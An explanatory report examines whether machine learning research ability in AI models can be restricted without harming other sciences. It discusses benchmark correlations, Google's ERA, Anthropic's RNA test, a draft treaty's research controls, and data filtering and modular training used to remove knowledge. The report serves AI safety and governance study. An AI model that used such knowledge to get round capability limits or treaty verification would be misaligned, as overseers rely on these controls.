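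Developers can shift a model's strengths somewhat, but the shifts so far have been small compared with the differences in general ability. A limit on machine learning research would need a much larger shift, towards a model that is excellent at biology but poor at the long coding tasks Claude does best. That would be awkward, because biologists need that kind of coding too.

Krakauer finds signs of specialisation too. One component explained 92% of the variance on the five tests among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies trying different designs and training models specifically for code. The samples are tiny, but if that explanation is right, the general factor comes partly from companies building their models in similar ways.

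Krakauer also argues, less convincingly, that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Krakauer bases this on the correlations that remained after subtracting the first component from the scores, which were negative for seven of the ten pairs of tests and averaged −0.24 over all ten. But the first component is close to each model's average, so subtracting it forces the remainders to offset each other. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation should be near −1/4 even if no trade-offs exist. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with writing short programs (0.53).

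### What correlations leave open

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve the model only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they pay to develop them all because customers want them all.

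In the deep world, a developer could not weaken a model's machine learning research ability without also weakening its ability in biology, while in the contingent world the developer could limit machine learning research ability alone by no longer paying to develop it.

Suppose a company trains five models, each on twice as much chemistry text and twice as much machine learning text as the one before, and that skill in each subject depends only on the amount of text about it. Scores in the two subjects would rise together almost perfectly. Yet if the company left the machine learning text out of the fifth model's training data, that model would be just as good at chemistry. Developers trained all the models in the studies above on everything available, so those models cannot show what happens when a developer leaves a subject out. That would take an experiment that removes one subject and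 then measures ability in the others.

There is little evidence about which world we are in. Epoch AI sees the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not automatically make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A stronger sign is that developers spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would hardly need if one general ability determined performance in every field. But that training might also improve models at other tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they were not trained on and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models were trained on.

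Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three kinds of test that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated strongly (0.86) with the models' average on eleven standard tests. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but at least one kind of reasoning may be largely separate from the general factor.

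Correlations are better evidence about what will happen without a limit. Zhu predicted scores on each of four tests of professional or tool-using work from scores on the other eleven tests. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%, but the average did better than the factors when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. A developer that keeps improving a general model for the sake of biology should therefore expect it to get better at machine learning research too, unless the developer acts to prevent this, which it would have to do again for every new model.

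### Scores on research tasks

Most of the tests behind these figures use questions with known answers. Krakauer's five tests consist of exam questions, mathematics problems and short programming exercises. Zhu's twelve include harder work, such as research-level physics problems, but none requires a model to choose an unanswered question and find a way to answer it. The general factor might mostly measure how well models take exams.

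Zhu's data contain one hint that research skills could separate. After removing the time trend, Zhu extracted three factors instead of one. A test of coding in a terminal had a weight of 1.01 on the first factor and 0.03 on the third, while CritPt, a physics test, had weights of 0.02 and 0.99. These are about the closest tests in the set to AI engineering and physics research. But none of the standard rules Zhu applied for choosing the number of factors supported three, and the first and third factors had a correlation of 0.67. Most models also scored close to zero on CritPt, so a few strong models largely determine its correlations with the other tests.

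The Scientific Discovery Evaluation is closer to real research. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics to choose projects they cared about and split them into typical tasks, called scenarios. For example, a project on new ways to make the malaria drug artemisinin involves predicting the products of reactions and working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. The specialists then approved 1,125 questions based on these scenarios. In a second part, models had to work on whole projects by proposing hypotheses, getting results from simulations or experiments, and revising their ideas.

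The best scores on the questions were 0.75 in materials science, 0.71 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. The differences within a field were much larger. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 0.85 at planning how to synthesise a molecule and 0.23 at working out structures from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. If skills vary this much within one science, a single measure of ability in chemistry is too broad to show what a limit has spared, because a model might keep its average score and lose the one skill that a laboratory needs.

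Some of the other results support a common ability. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did better in all four sciences than DeepSeek-V3.1, which Song and colleagues describe as having the same base model. The reasoning training was not specific to any of the four, so this comparison is better evidence of transfer than a correlation across unrelated models. But making GPT-5 reason for longer brought little further gain on most of the science questions, even though similar models were setting records in coding and mathematics.

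The leading models from four companies also tended to do well or badly on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the scores of every pair of models had a correlation above 0.8 across scenarios. Song and colleagues think the cause is probably similar training data and objectives. That would fit the contingent world, because different data could then produce different strengths. On the full projects, the best model varied by project, and some models made progress despite scoring poorly on the related questions. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would score higher.

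The evaluation has no machine learning projects, so it cannot show whether a model's skill at them rises with its skill at chemistry. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* has the same gap, as it tests 15 models on data analysis in biology, chemistry, physics, geography and environmental science. The models were good at describing data and much worse at some of the more demanding kinds of analysis, so performance again depended heavily on the type of task.

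No study from 2026 seems to have compared a large set of models' scores on machine learning research tasks with their scores on research tasks in biology, chemistry or physics. That comparison would be the most direct evidence on whether a limit could spare other sciences, and tests that could be used for it already exist. *EvoMaster* (2026), which presents a framework for building research agents, describes both MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions, and Frontier Science, a test of reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on open scientific problems. The current index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a quarter of its weight to coding and a quarter to science, including 70 science tasks that models carry out in a terminal.

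Someone could soon correlate the coding and science parts of that index, but coding is only one component of machine learning research. Some of the coding and science tasks also use the same kind of terminal, so skill at operating a terminal would raise scores on both. A convincing study would compare models released within a few months of each other, test each field in several formats, and include some models deliberately trained on different mixtures of subjects.

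### One risk threshold for several fields

Companies have to make decisions before such data are available. Anthropic's safety policy has a single threshold for automated research in key domains, and it covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

The grouping could be based simply on the assumption that very fast progress in any of these fields would be dangerous. In that case, it would not matter whether AI became good at all four at the same time. Anthropic could watch each field separately and respond to whichever sped up first.

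A company has far more opportunity to test its models on AI research, which its own staff do every day, than on weapons or energy research. But using the AI results as a guide to the other fields requires a stronger assumption, that ability rises at a similar pace in all four. The general factor gives this assumption some support, though mainly through exam-like tests. Robotics and energy research also depend on slow physical experiments, so ability in those fields may well lag behind ability in AI research.

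Even if a developer managed to remove only a model's machine learning research ability, the model could still be very good at designing weapons, so it might not be safe to use without limits in every other science. Anthropic's threshold would cover that danger, unlike a limit aimed only at machine learning.

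## Machine learning inside biology, chemistry and physics

Correlations between test scores matter less where the scientific work is itself machine learning. A laboratory that has measured gene activity in half a million cells has too many to label by hand. A researcher instead trains a classifier on cells whose type is already known, tests it on cells left out of training, and uses it to label the rest. Although the question is biological, the work consists of choosing a network, cleaning data and finding out why the test score is suspiciously high. An AI model that had lost these skills would be less useful to the laboratory, however much cell biology it knew.

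### How many papers use machine learning

The largest count of such work comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*. They searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, whose researchers develop AI methods. They trained BERT, a language model, to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. Checked against human experts' choices, BERT had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 means it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. *Nature* published the study in January 2026 as *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, with the same main figures.

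The 0.75% figure is an average over 45 years, and few scientists used machine learning for most of that time, so it poorly reflects current use. Between 1980 and 2025, the share of AI papers rose about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology.

Other counts are more recent or use a different definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the share of papers in the Web of Science, a research database, that relate to AI. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched titles and abstracts for 255 machine learning techniques. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, counted only papers that used a foundation model, a large pretrained model that others can reuse for many tasks. They classified the sentences around each citation to separate papers that ran a model from papers that only mentioned one.

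| Study | What it counts | Period | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | use of AI methods in six natural sciences | 1980–2025 | 0.75% |
| Stanford HAI | AI-related papers in the natural sciences | 2025 | 6.8% overall; Earth science 8.8%, life sciences 6.5%, physical sciences 5.8% |
| Méndez Isla and colleagues | papers that name a machine learning technique | 1990–2025 | neuroscience 5%, medicine 3% |
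| Trišović and colleagues | use of foundation models in all fields | 2024 | 1.5% |

The Stanford figures are the best guide to the trend. All four shares were below 1% in 2010, and the number of AI-related papers in the natural sciences grew by about 26% in 2025 alone, to roughly 80,150. But these figures probably overstate how much scientists use AI, because they include papers that only mention it. According to *When AI Meets Science* (2026), papers that adopted AI and papers that used its vocabulary stayed close in number only until 2002 in the life sciences and 2014 in medicine. The count by Méndez Isla and colleagues is probably also too high, because it includes linear regression, which predates computers. The foundation-model count is too low, because it leaves out small networks that scientists trained from scratch. The true share for the natural sciences in 2025 was probably a few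 per cent and rising fast.

A ban would affect these papers to different degrees. A chemist who runs a finished model needs little machine learning skill, while one who retrains it on new molecules needs more. One who designs a new kind of model is effectively doing machine learning research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) sorts 1.1 million publications in roughly this way. About half of the AI papers in its sample used AI as a tool, 41% adapted existing methods and 9% made foundational advances, though the proportions may differ between sciences.

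Trišović and colleagues found less adaptation, probably because they counted only changes to the weights of foundation models. In 2024, 1.1% of all papers used a foundation model unmodified and 0.3% customised one. But over three years, customisation grew by 68% a year in chemistry, 63% in physics and 28% in biology. About 20,700 papers across all fields customised a model in 2023.

Many sciences now have their own large models, each of which someone had to design and train. Stanford HAI lists AION-1, trained on data from more than 200 million stars, galaxies and other celestial objects, and MACE-MP-0, which predicts how atoms interact in nearly any material.

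AI systems have begun to build such models too. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model in June 2026, worked on genomics for over a week with little supervision. It gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine learning model to match cells that have the same function in distantly related animals. According to The Decoder, this model outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. People who worry about AI improving AI are concerned about this kind of result, although this model was built for biology.

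### How ERA writes scientific software

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), which is designed to write programs that score as high as possible on a given measure of quality. Much scientific software can be scored this way. A weather model can be judged by how closely its forecasts match the weather, and a program that predicts protein shapes by how closely its predictions match the shapes found in laboratories.

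A scientist gives ERA a description of the problem, the data and a way to score solutions. A language model writes a solution in Python, and ERA runs the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and scores it. ERA then gives the model the code and its score and prompts it for a better version. It repeats this for hundreds of versions, and the score usually stops rising between the 300th and the 1,000th. Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model from 2025, and its weights stayed fixed throughout.

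The versions form a tree, because each new program descends from an older one. A tree search chooses which program to develop next, by a rule close to the one in TTT-Discover. It picks the version u with the highest value of

R(u) + c · (1/n) · √N / (1 + V(u))

Here R(u) is the rank of u among all versions, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and n is the number of versions. V(u) starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every descendant of u, and N is the sum of V(u) over all versions. The constant c again weights exploration, and Aygün and colleagues set it to 1. ERA uses ranks instead of scores so that the same c works for any problem.

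If the tree holds 100 versions and the counts add up to 400, the second term is 0.10 for a version with no descendants and 0.02 for a version with eight. The difference of 0.08 equals about eight places in the ranking, so ERA will sometimes build on a version with no descendants instead of a well-explored leader ranked several places above it.

Scientists can also add ideas to the prompt, such as a summary of a published method, a suggestion from an AI that looks through the literature, or two earlier solutions with a request to combine them. The language model turns the idea into code, which the search then improves.

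Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. They chose 16 practice contests from 2023, in which entrants predict a number or category from a dataset, and submitted ERA's programs to the public leaderboards, where thousands of people had competed. They used the results to set c. They also tried several more complicated designs but kept the simple one because it ranked highest on average. This design easily beat both a single answer from the language model and the best of 1,000 separate answers.

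ERA's developers started with Kaggle contests because these are quick to run and need complex code but no sophisticated science. They then applied ERA to six scientific and technical benchmarks, in genomics, public health, satellite images, the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish brain, general forecasting and difficult integrals. Apart from the integrals, these are mostly prediction or data analysis problems much like those on Kaggle. A language model with no skill at machine learning would have failed at the contests, before ERA was applied to any science.

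### ERA's results on cells and hospital admissions

When several laboratories measure gene activity in single cells, their results differ for non-biological reasons, such as the equipment or the day. Batch integration removes these differences while trying to keep the real ones between cell types. Nearly 300 programs already do this. Aygün and colleagues let ERA improve its programs on one dataset, then scored them on six others, totaling about 1.7 million cells, from the public benchmark OpenProblems. The overall score averages 13 measures, some of which reward removing the unwanted differences and others keeping the real ones.

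With no guidance, ERA wrote a method similar to ComBat, the best published method on the leaderboard, and improved on it. Aygün and colleagues then gave ERA summaries of nine published methods, and its versions beat eight of the originals. The best result, 14% above ComBat's overall score, came from a version of BBKNN, which links each cell to its closest matches in every batch. The published BBKNN looks for these matches in data that still contain the batch differences. On its 429th attempt, ERA corrected the data with ComBat first. Adding the same step to the published program by hand improved that as well, which suggests that combining the two methods caused the improvement.

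Aygün and colleagues then had ERA combine 11 methods in all 55 pairs, and 24 of the combinations beat both of the methods they combined. They also tried 21 ideas from two other Google systems. Altogether, 40 of ERA's 87 methods beat everything published on the leaderboard, which covered 15 leading methods in July 2025.

Each week, dozens of teams send the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The CDC's forecasting hub combines them into an ensemble that has long been the standard to beat. Each forecast gives a range, and the error score penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the true number. For a forecast of a single number, the score would be the size of the error. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's average score was 26, about 10% lower than the ensemble's 29.

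ERA made these forecasts after the fact, choosing each week's program based on the previous six weeks. Such tests can make a method look better than it is, because its designers already know how the season went. However, the earlier result is easier to believe because *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that Google's later forecasts consistently ranked at or near the top of the CDC's leaderboards for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus.

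Neither result makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, so a narrow limit on machine learning research would not cover them. The forecasts combine historical averages, recent trends and decision trees, and the cell method uses no neural network. But to write them, the language model had to choose which features of the data to use, avoid fitting the noise in past data, combine methods and test the result on held-out data. A researcher trying to improve a language model's training does all of this too.

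Banning search programs like ERA would not remove the skill. When Aygün and colleagues tried GPT-5 on the cell problem without ERA's search, the best of many separate attempts scored 0.674, about the same as the 0.667 GPT-5 reached with it. Search still helped on a flu-forecasting task, but a good enough model can solve easier problems without it.

Aygün and colleagues distinguish this kind of optimisation from scientific discovery, which also requires reasoning about causes and mechanisms. A better forecast of hospital admissions does not explain why infections rise. ERA's results, like those of TTT-Discover, cover only problems whose solutions can be scored.

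### An RNA test that is also a machine learning test

In some tests, skill at biology and skill at machine learning are almost impossible to tell apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports one such test. (The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards.) Anthropic uses the test as an early sign of whether a model could help design new biological weapons. Anthropic's partner, Dyno Therapeutics, has given the test to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

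Each participant receives a set of RNA sequences, which are strings built from four chemical letters, and a laboratory measurement for each sequence, but isn't told what was measured. Participants have to predict the measurement for further sequences and then design new sequences that score as high as possible. Because they don't know the purpose of the RNA, a biology textbook is of limited help. Anthropic lists finding patterns in the data and "engineering expressive model architectures" among the skills needed.

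A natural approach is to train a network to predict the number from the sequence, then search for sequences with high predictions. The search will also find sequences whose predictions are too high, so a careful designer stays fairly close to sequences in the data, where predictions are more reliable. This gives up some chance of an exceptional result.

Dyno scored the predictions by how well they ranked the sequences, and the designs by the true value of the best one. People had two to three hours. The models had two hours, a graphics chip and standard scientific software, and made eight attempts each. On prediction, Mythos 5 beat the 90th percentile of human participants. Its average design score was above their 75th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. Some of the people probably took the test years ago with older tools, so the comparison may slightly overstate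 the model's relative performance.

Anthropic also ran a longer version that gave the models eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview and up to 24 hours to improve on them. Mythos 5 did better than before on nearly every measure. It had to read earlier results, decide what to change and try again, which is much of the research process on a small scale.

If a developer removed a model's skill at designing and training neural networks, the model's score on this test would very likely fall. The developer could not tell from the score how much ability in biology the model had also lost.

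A companion test separates the two skills somewhat better. Gene therapies often use a harmless virus to carry DNA into cells, and the models had to predict whether each of 1,000 altered versions of the virus's shell would assemble properly. In one condition they had to reason from what they knew, without training data or a protein model. In others they could use ESM-2, an existing protein language model, or train their own on public data. Every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat a simple use of ESM-2 by reasoning alone, so some of this biology does not depend on training a network.

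One set of public data came from a different variant of the virus. Several earlier models did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of better scientific judgement. Noticing that a dataset will mislead a model is also one of the more valuable skills in machine learning.

### What Article VIII permits

Even if developers cannot build a model that is good at other sciences but poor at machine learning research, lawmakers may still be able to restrict machine learning projects separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that is meant to do this. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic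 operations and monitor those above 10²². By the paper's estimate, training gpt-oss-120b, the model behind TTT-Discover, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Because better methods can make up for less computing power, Article VIII of the treaty also restricts AI research.

The article applies to research that would make the treaty harder to verify or would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. It lists better chips, better ways of making chips, and training methods that work outside monitored data centres or evade the limits on training. It also lists improved training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" increase its capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing power it needs, and this item matters most to other sciences.

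The application exemption covers research that focuses on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or scientific discovery, and does not advance general cognitive capabilities towards superintelligence. Such research is "permitted and encouraged", and the examples include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. A scientist can state a project's purpose at the start, but may not know its effect on general AI until someone tries the method on a general system.

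A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would handle doubtful cases. It would decide which restricted research to allow under monitoring and which to prohibit, answer researchers' questions about the boundary, and revise the definitions as the field changes. Scher and colleagues compare it to the American agency that rules on what counts as a nuclear secret. They hope the restriction will have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if it has to be fairly broad within AI.

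The notes on the article go further than the article itself, calling for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, with no requirement that the gain be significant or dramatic. Most progress in AI comes from small improvements, so this difference could decide many cases. A training method that saves 5% of the computing power, for example, would be legal under the article but illegal under the notes. Negligible damage to other sciences is much more plausible under the article's wording.

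### Four projects under the exemption

Tuning an existing model on cell data is clearly legal, because it serves a specific application and produces no new training method. It also needs little computing power. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so tuning a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the level at which monitoring starts. A model with a billion weights would reach that level only after about 1.7 trillion tokens, and nearly three quarters of the foundation models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights. A laboratory with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep its chips in a monitored facility, but the research behind most of the papers that Trišović and colleagues counted could probably go ahead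 as before.

A new architecture for proteins is a harder case. Suppose a team invents a network design that predicts protein shapes from a tenth of the usual data. The project meets the first condition because its purpose is drug discovery. It meets the second only if the design does not also make language models much better. Designs do spread between fields. For example, researchers created the Transformer for language, and versions of it now simulate physics. The article does not specify who must check for such an effect, or how. The obvious check is to train a language model with the new design, but that might itself be restricted research. If nobody runs the check, the team can honestly say that it knows of no general use.

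The treaty's training rules create a second problem for this team. In monitored runs, which use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would allow only approved methods, for example those on a list, and would treat any novel method as evidence of restricted research. A new protein architecture would not be on the list. Article VIII encourages the team to invent the design, but they could not train it at that scale until someone added it. No such check applies below 10²² operations, and good protein models can be small. Stanford HAI reports that MSAPairformer, with 111 million weights, beat the previous leading methods on a standard protein benchmark.

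Writing a faster kernel for a protein model, such as the TriMul kernel, is probably legal under the article. A kernel is software, so the rules on chips do not apply, and a protein model is not a general-purpose AI. The case is harder if the same trick speeds up language models. Merging steps to save memory traffic is already standard practice there, so a kernel that does only this adds nothing to general AI. If a new trick halved the compute needed to train language models, the Research Controls division would have to decide whether to restrict it, because the article does not define "dramatically". That gain is smaller than the yearly gain from better methods that Scher and colleagues assume, so the division could reasonably rule either way under the article, but the notes would require it to restrict the trick.

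Suppose a physicist trains a network to simulate hot plasma and finds a way to adjust the weights in a tenth of the usual steps. A colleague tries it on a small language model and gets the same saving. The physicist's purpose does not exempt the work, because the exemption also requires that it not advance general AI. A tenfold cut in the cost of training general-purpose systems is surely dramatic, so further research on the method would be restricted. If the division then prohibited it, member states could not fund, teach or publish it. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such "inadvertent discoveries".

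The treaty leaves open whether the physicist may keep using the method on plasma. Other physicists could check the results only if they knew how the network had learned, and anyone who knew that could apply the method to language. The division might allow the work under monitoring, with the details kept secret, or it might stop the work altogether. Either way, the rule would do some harm to physics, which is the collateral damage that Scher and colleagues hope to avoid. Such discoveries are probably rare, but the rule would take away the most useful ones.

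Such rulings could also burden ordinary research. If one in a hundred of the 20,700 papers that customised a foundation model in 2023 had raised a question about the boundary, the division would have had about 200 questions to answer that year, not counting any about models built from scratch. Article IX would also allow American and Chinese auditors to work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, which might well include a company that designs new networks for proteins.

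When an AI does the research, the exemption has a further weakness, because it applies to projects and does not limit the AI's abilities. An AI that designs a network for proteins has to be good at designing networks, and whoever runs it can ask for a better language model next. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much in this way. That was reasonable then, but by November 2026 AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Scher and colleagues also warned that verifying what an existing AI is working on is much harder than verifying whether someone is training a new one. Inspectors would now have to verify what existing AIs are working on to enforce the exemption.

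## Removing machine learning knowledge during training

Inspectors would have much less to verify if an AI had never learned machine learning. A developer can try to withhold the subject by changing the training text or by controlling which weights text about it can change. Researchers have tested three ways of doing this, mostly on medical and biological knowledge.

### Filtering whole documents

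The simplest form of data filtering drops entire documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then used a program to search the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained at most one of the terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier can check the rest and restore the harmless ones, but O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main stage of pretraining they dropped every document that contained two or more of the terms.

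They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. Extra copies of permitted text replaced what the filter had removed, so every model trained on the same amount. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of hazardous biology that scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no net loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 school and university subjects outside biology. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

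These models were much weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests mostly used multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

Anthropic has tried something similar with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) reports that filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly. But the model knew little about the subject to begin with, so this is a fairly weak test of removal.

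Small choices in the filter can greatly affect the result. Chen and colleagues added a second check to their filter, using the classifier that was best of six at recognising harmful text in a trial on artificial documents. The trained model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also cites a study that found one kind of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

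### Filtering single tokens

Documents often mix subjects. If a news story says that the mayor, who takes warfarin for a heart condition, opened a bridge, a document filter has to keep the medical clause or discard the whole story. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, which can remove only the clause. They aimed to remove medicine while keeping biology, a closely related subject.

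Their classifier estimates how likely each token is to be medical, using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. The training program then ignores the medical tokens when it calculates the loss. In effect, the loss on a text becomes

L = −Σ m(t) · log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the model gave to the true token at position t, and m(t) is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Medical tokens therefore never push the weights towards predicting them. The model still sees them as context for the rest of the sentence, however, and may learn something that way. A stricter version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

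Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison at 521 million weights, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

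The best-known figure from this work is a 7,000-fold slowdown. The largest model trained with the stricter version of filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both figures measure how little medicine the models had learned, and teaching it to them afterwards takes far less computing power than 7,000 times the original training.

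Rathi and Radford separately measured how much further training on medical text the finished models needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to unwanted text. At the largest size, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as much medical text as the model treated with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

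### Steering a subject into weights that developers delete

Filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and a model can learn from it. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A second technique therefore lets the model train on the unwanted subject but confines most of what it learns about that subject to a small set of weights, which the developer later sets to zero.

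Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used this technique to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. In each layer of the network, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each place separately. The training program then handled the articles in three ways:

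- For an article labelled as biology, it calculated the loss as usual but changed only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, it switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- For the remaining articles, it trained the whole network normally.

The last group contains some biology that the labels missed, such as a passage on enzymes in an article about brewing. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, such passages tend to change those weights more than they change the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues tested how well this works by removing Spanish from a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, the model kept as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

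They compared their method with two filters on Wikipedia text. One filter dropped only articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The other also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any level of performance on other subjects, the model with deleted weights was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. It also learned everything else more slowly, which was equivalent to wasting about 5% or 6% of the computing power.

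### Modules that switch on and off

Deleting weights produces one restricted model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted a single network that could serve different users with different abilities. Their method, GRAM, adds several small modules to each layer, next to a large core. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σ m(i) · E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E_1 is the core, E_2 onwards are the modules, and m(i) is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

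Roland and colleagues made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a now uncommon programming language. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module are both on. This training always updates the module's weights but updates the core's only half the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. The core also trains on general text, sometimes with a random module switched on so that it learns to work alongside modules. The developer can later turn off any combination of the four modules, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each.

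In the main test, with 800 million weights, GRAM nearly matched separately filtered models in what it kept and what it lost. Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison for a version that kept only virology, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further its performance on the switched-off subjects fell behind an unrestricted model's. Performance on general text changed little.

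GRAM also removes knowledge more effectively than filtering when half of the labels are missing. Roland and colleagues report that a model trained with GRAM predicted the removed subjects as well as an unrestricted model does 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. A model at 60% still knows a lot of virology, for example, but part of that figure reflects ordinary English and general science, which help a model predict any technical text.

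### What happens to neighbouring subjects

The retain/forget trade-off is how much ability a model loses in permitted subjects for a given loss of ability in the removed subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a very favourable trade-off in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with the proteins of viruses left out. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. Enlarging the filtered model from 8 million to 3 billion weights improved its predictions 36% as much as it did an unfiltered model's on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins.

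| Study | Subject removed | Largest model, in weights | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | no net loss seen outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues | weapons of mass destruction | not published | no significant drop; chemistry and biology suffer first under a stricter filter |
| Rathi and Radford | medicine | 1.8 billion | biology slightly worse, other sciences unchanged |
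| Shilov and colleagues | biology | 254 million | medicine, chemistry and environment worse |
| Roland and colleagues | virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion | little change on general text |
| Maiwald and colleagues | viral proteins | 3 billion | other proteins almost unchanged |

In all of these experiments, removing a subject made the model worse at closely related subjects but did little or no harm to distant ones. The Wikipedia experiment shows this most clearly. Removing only the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained on everything, and the wider filter made it worse still. Both filtered models were better at history and culture because they spent more of their training on those subjects.

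*Position* (2026), a paper on what "machine unlearning" should mean, explains why some of this damage is unavoidable. If text on one subject helps a model learn another, a model that has never seen that text must be worse at both. The protein models evidently learned little about other proteins from viral ones, so removing the viral proteins did almost no damage. The trade-off for machine learning depends on how much its literature helps a model learn other sciences.

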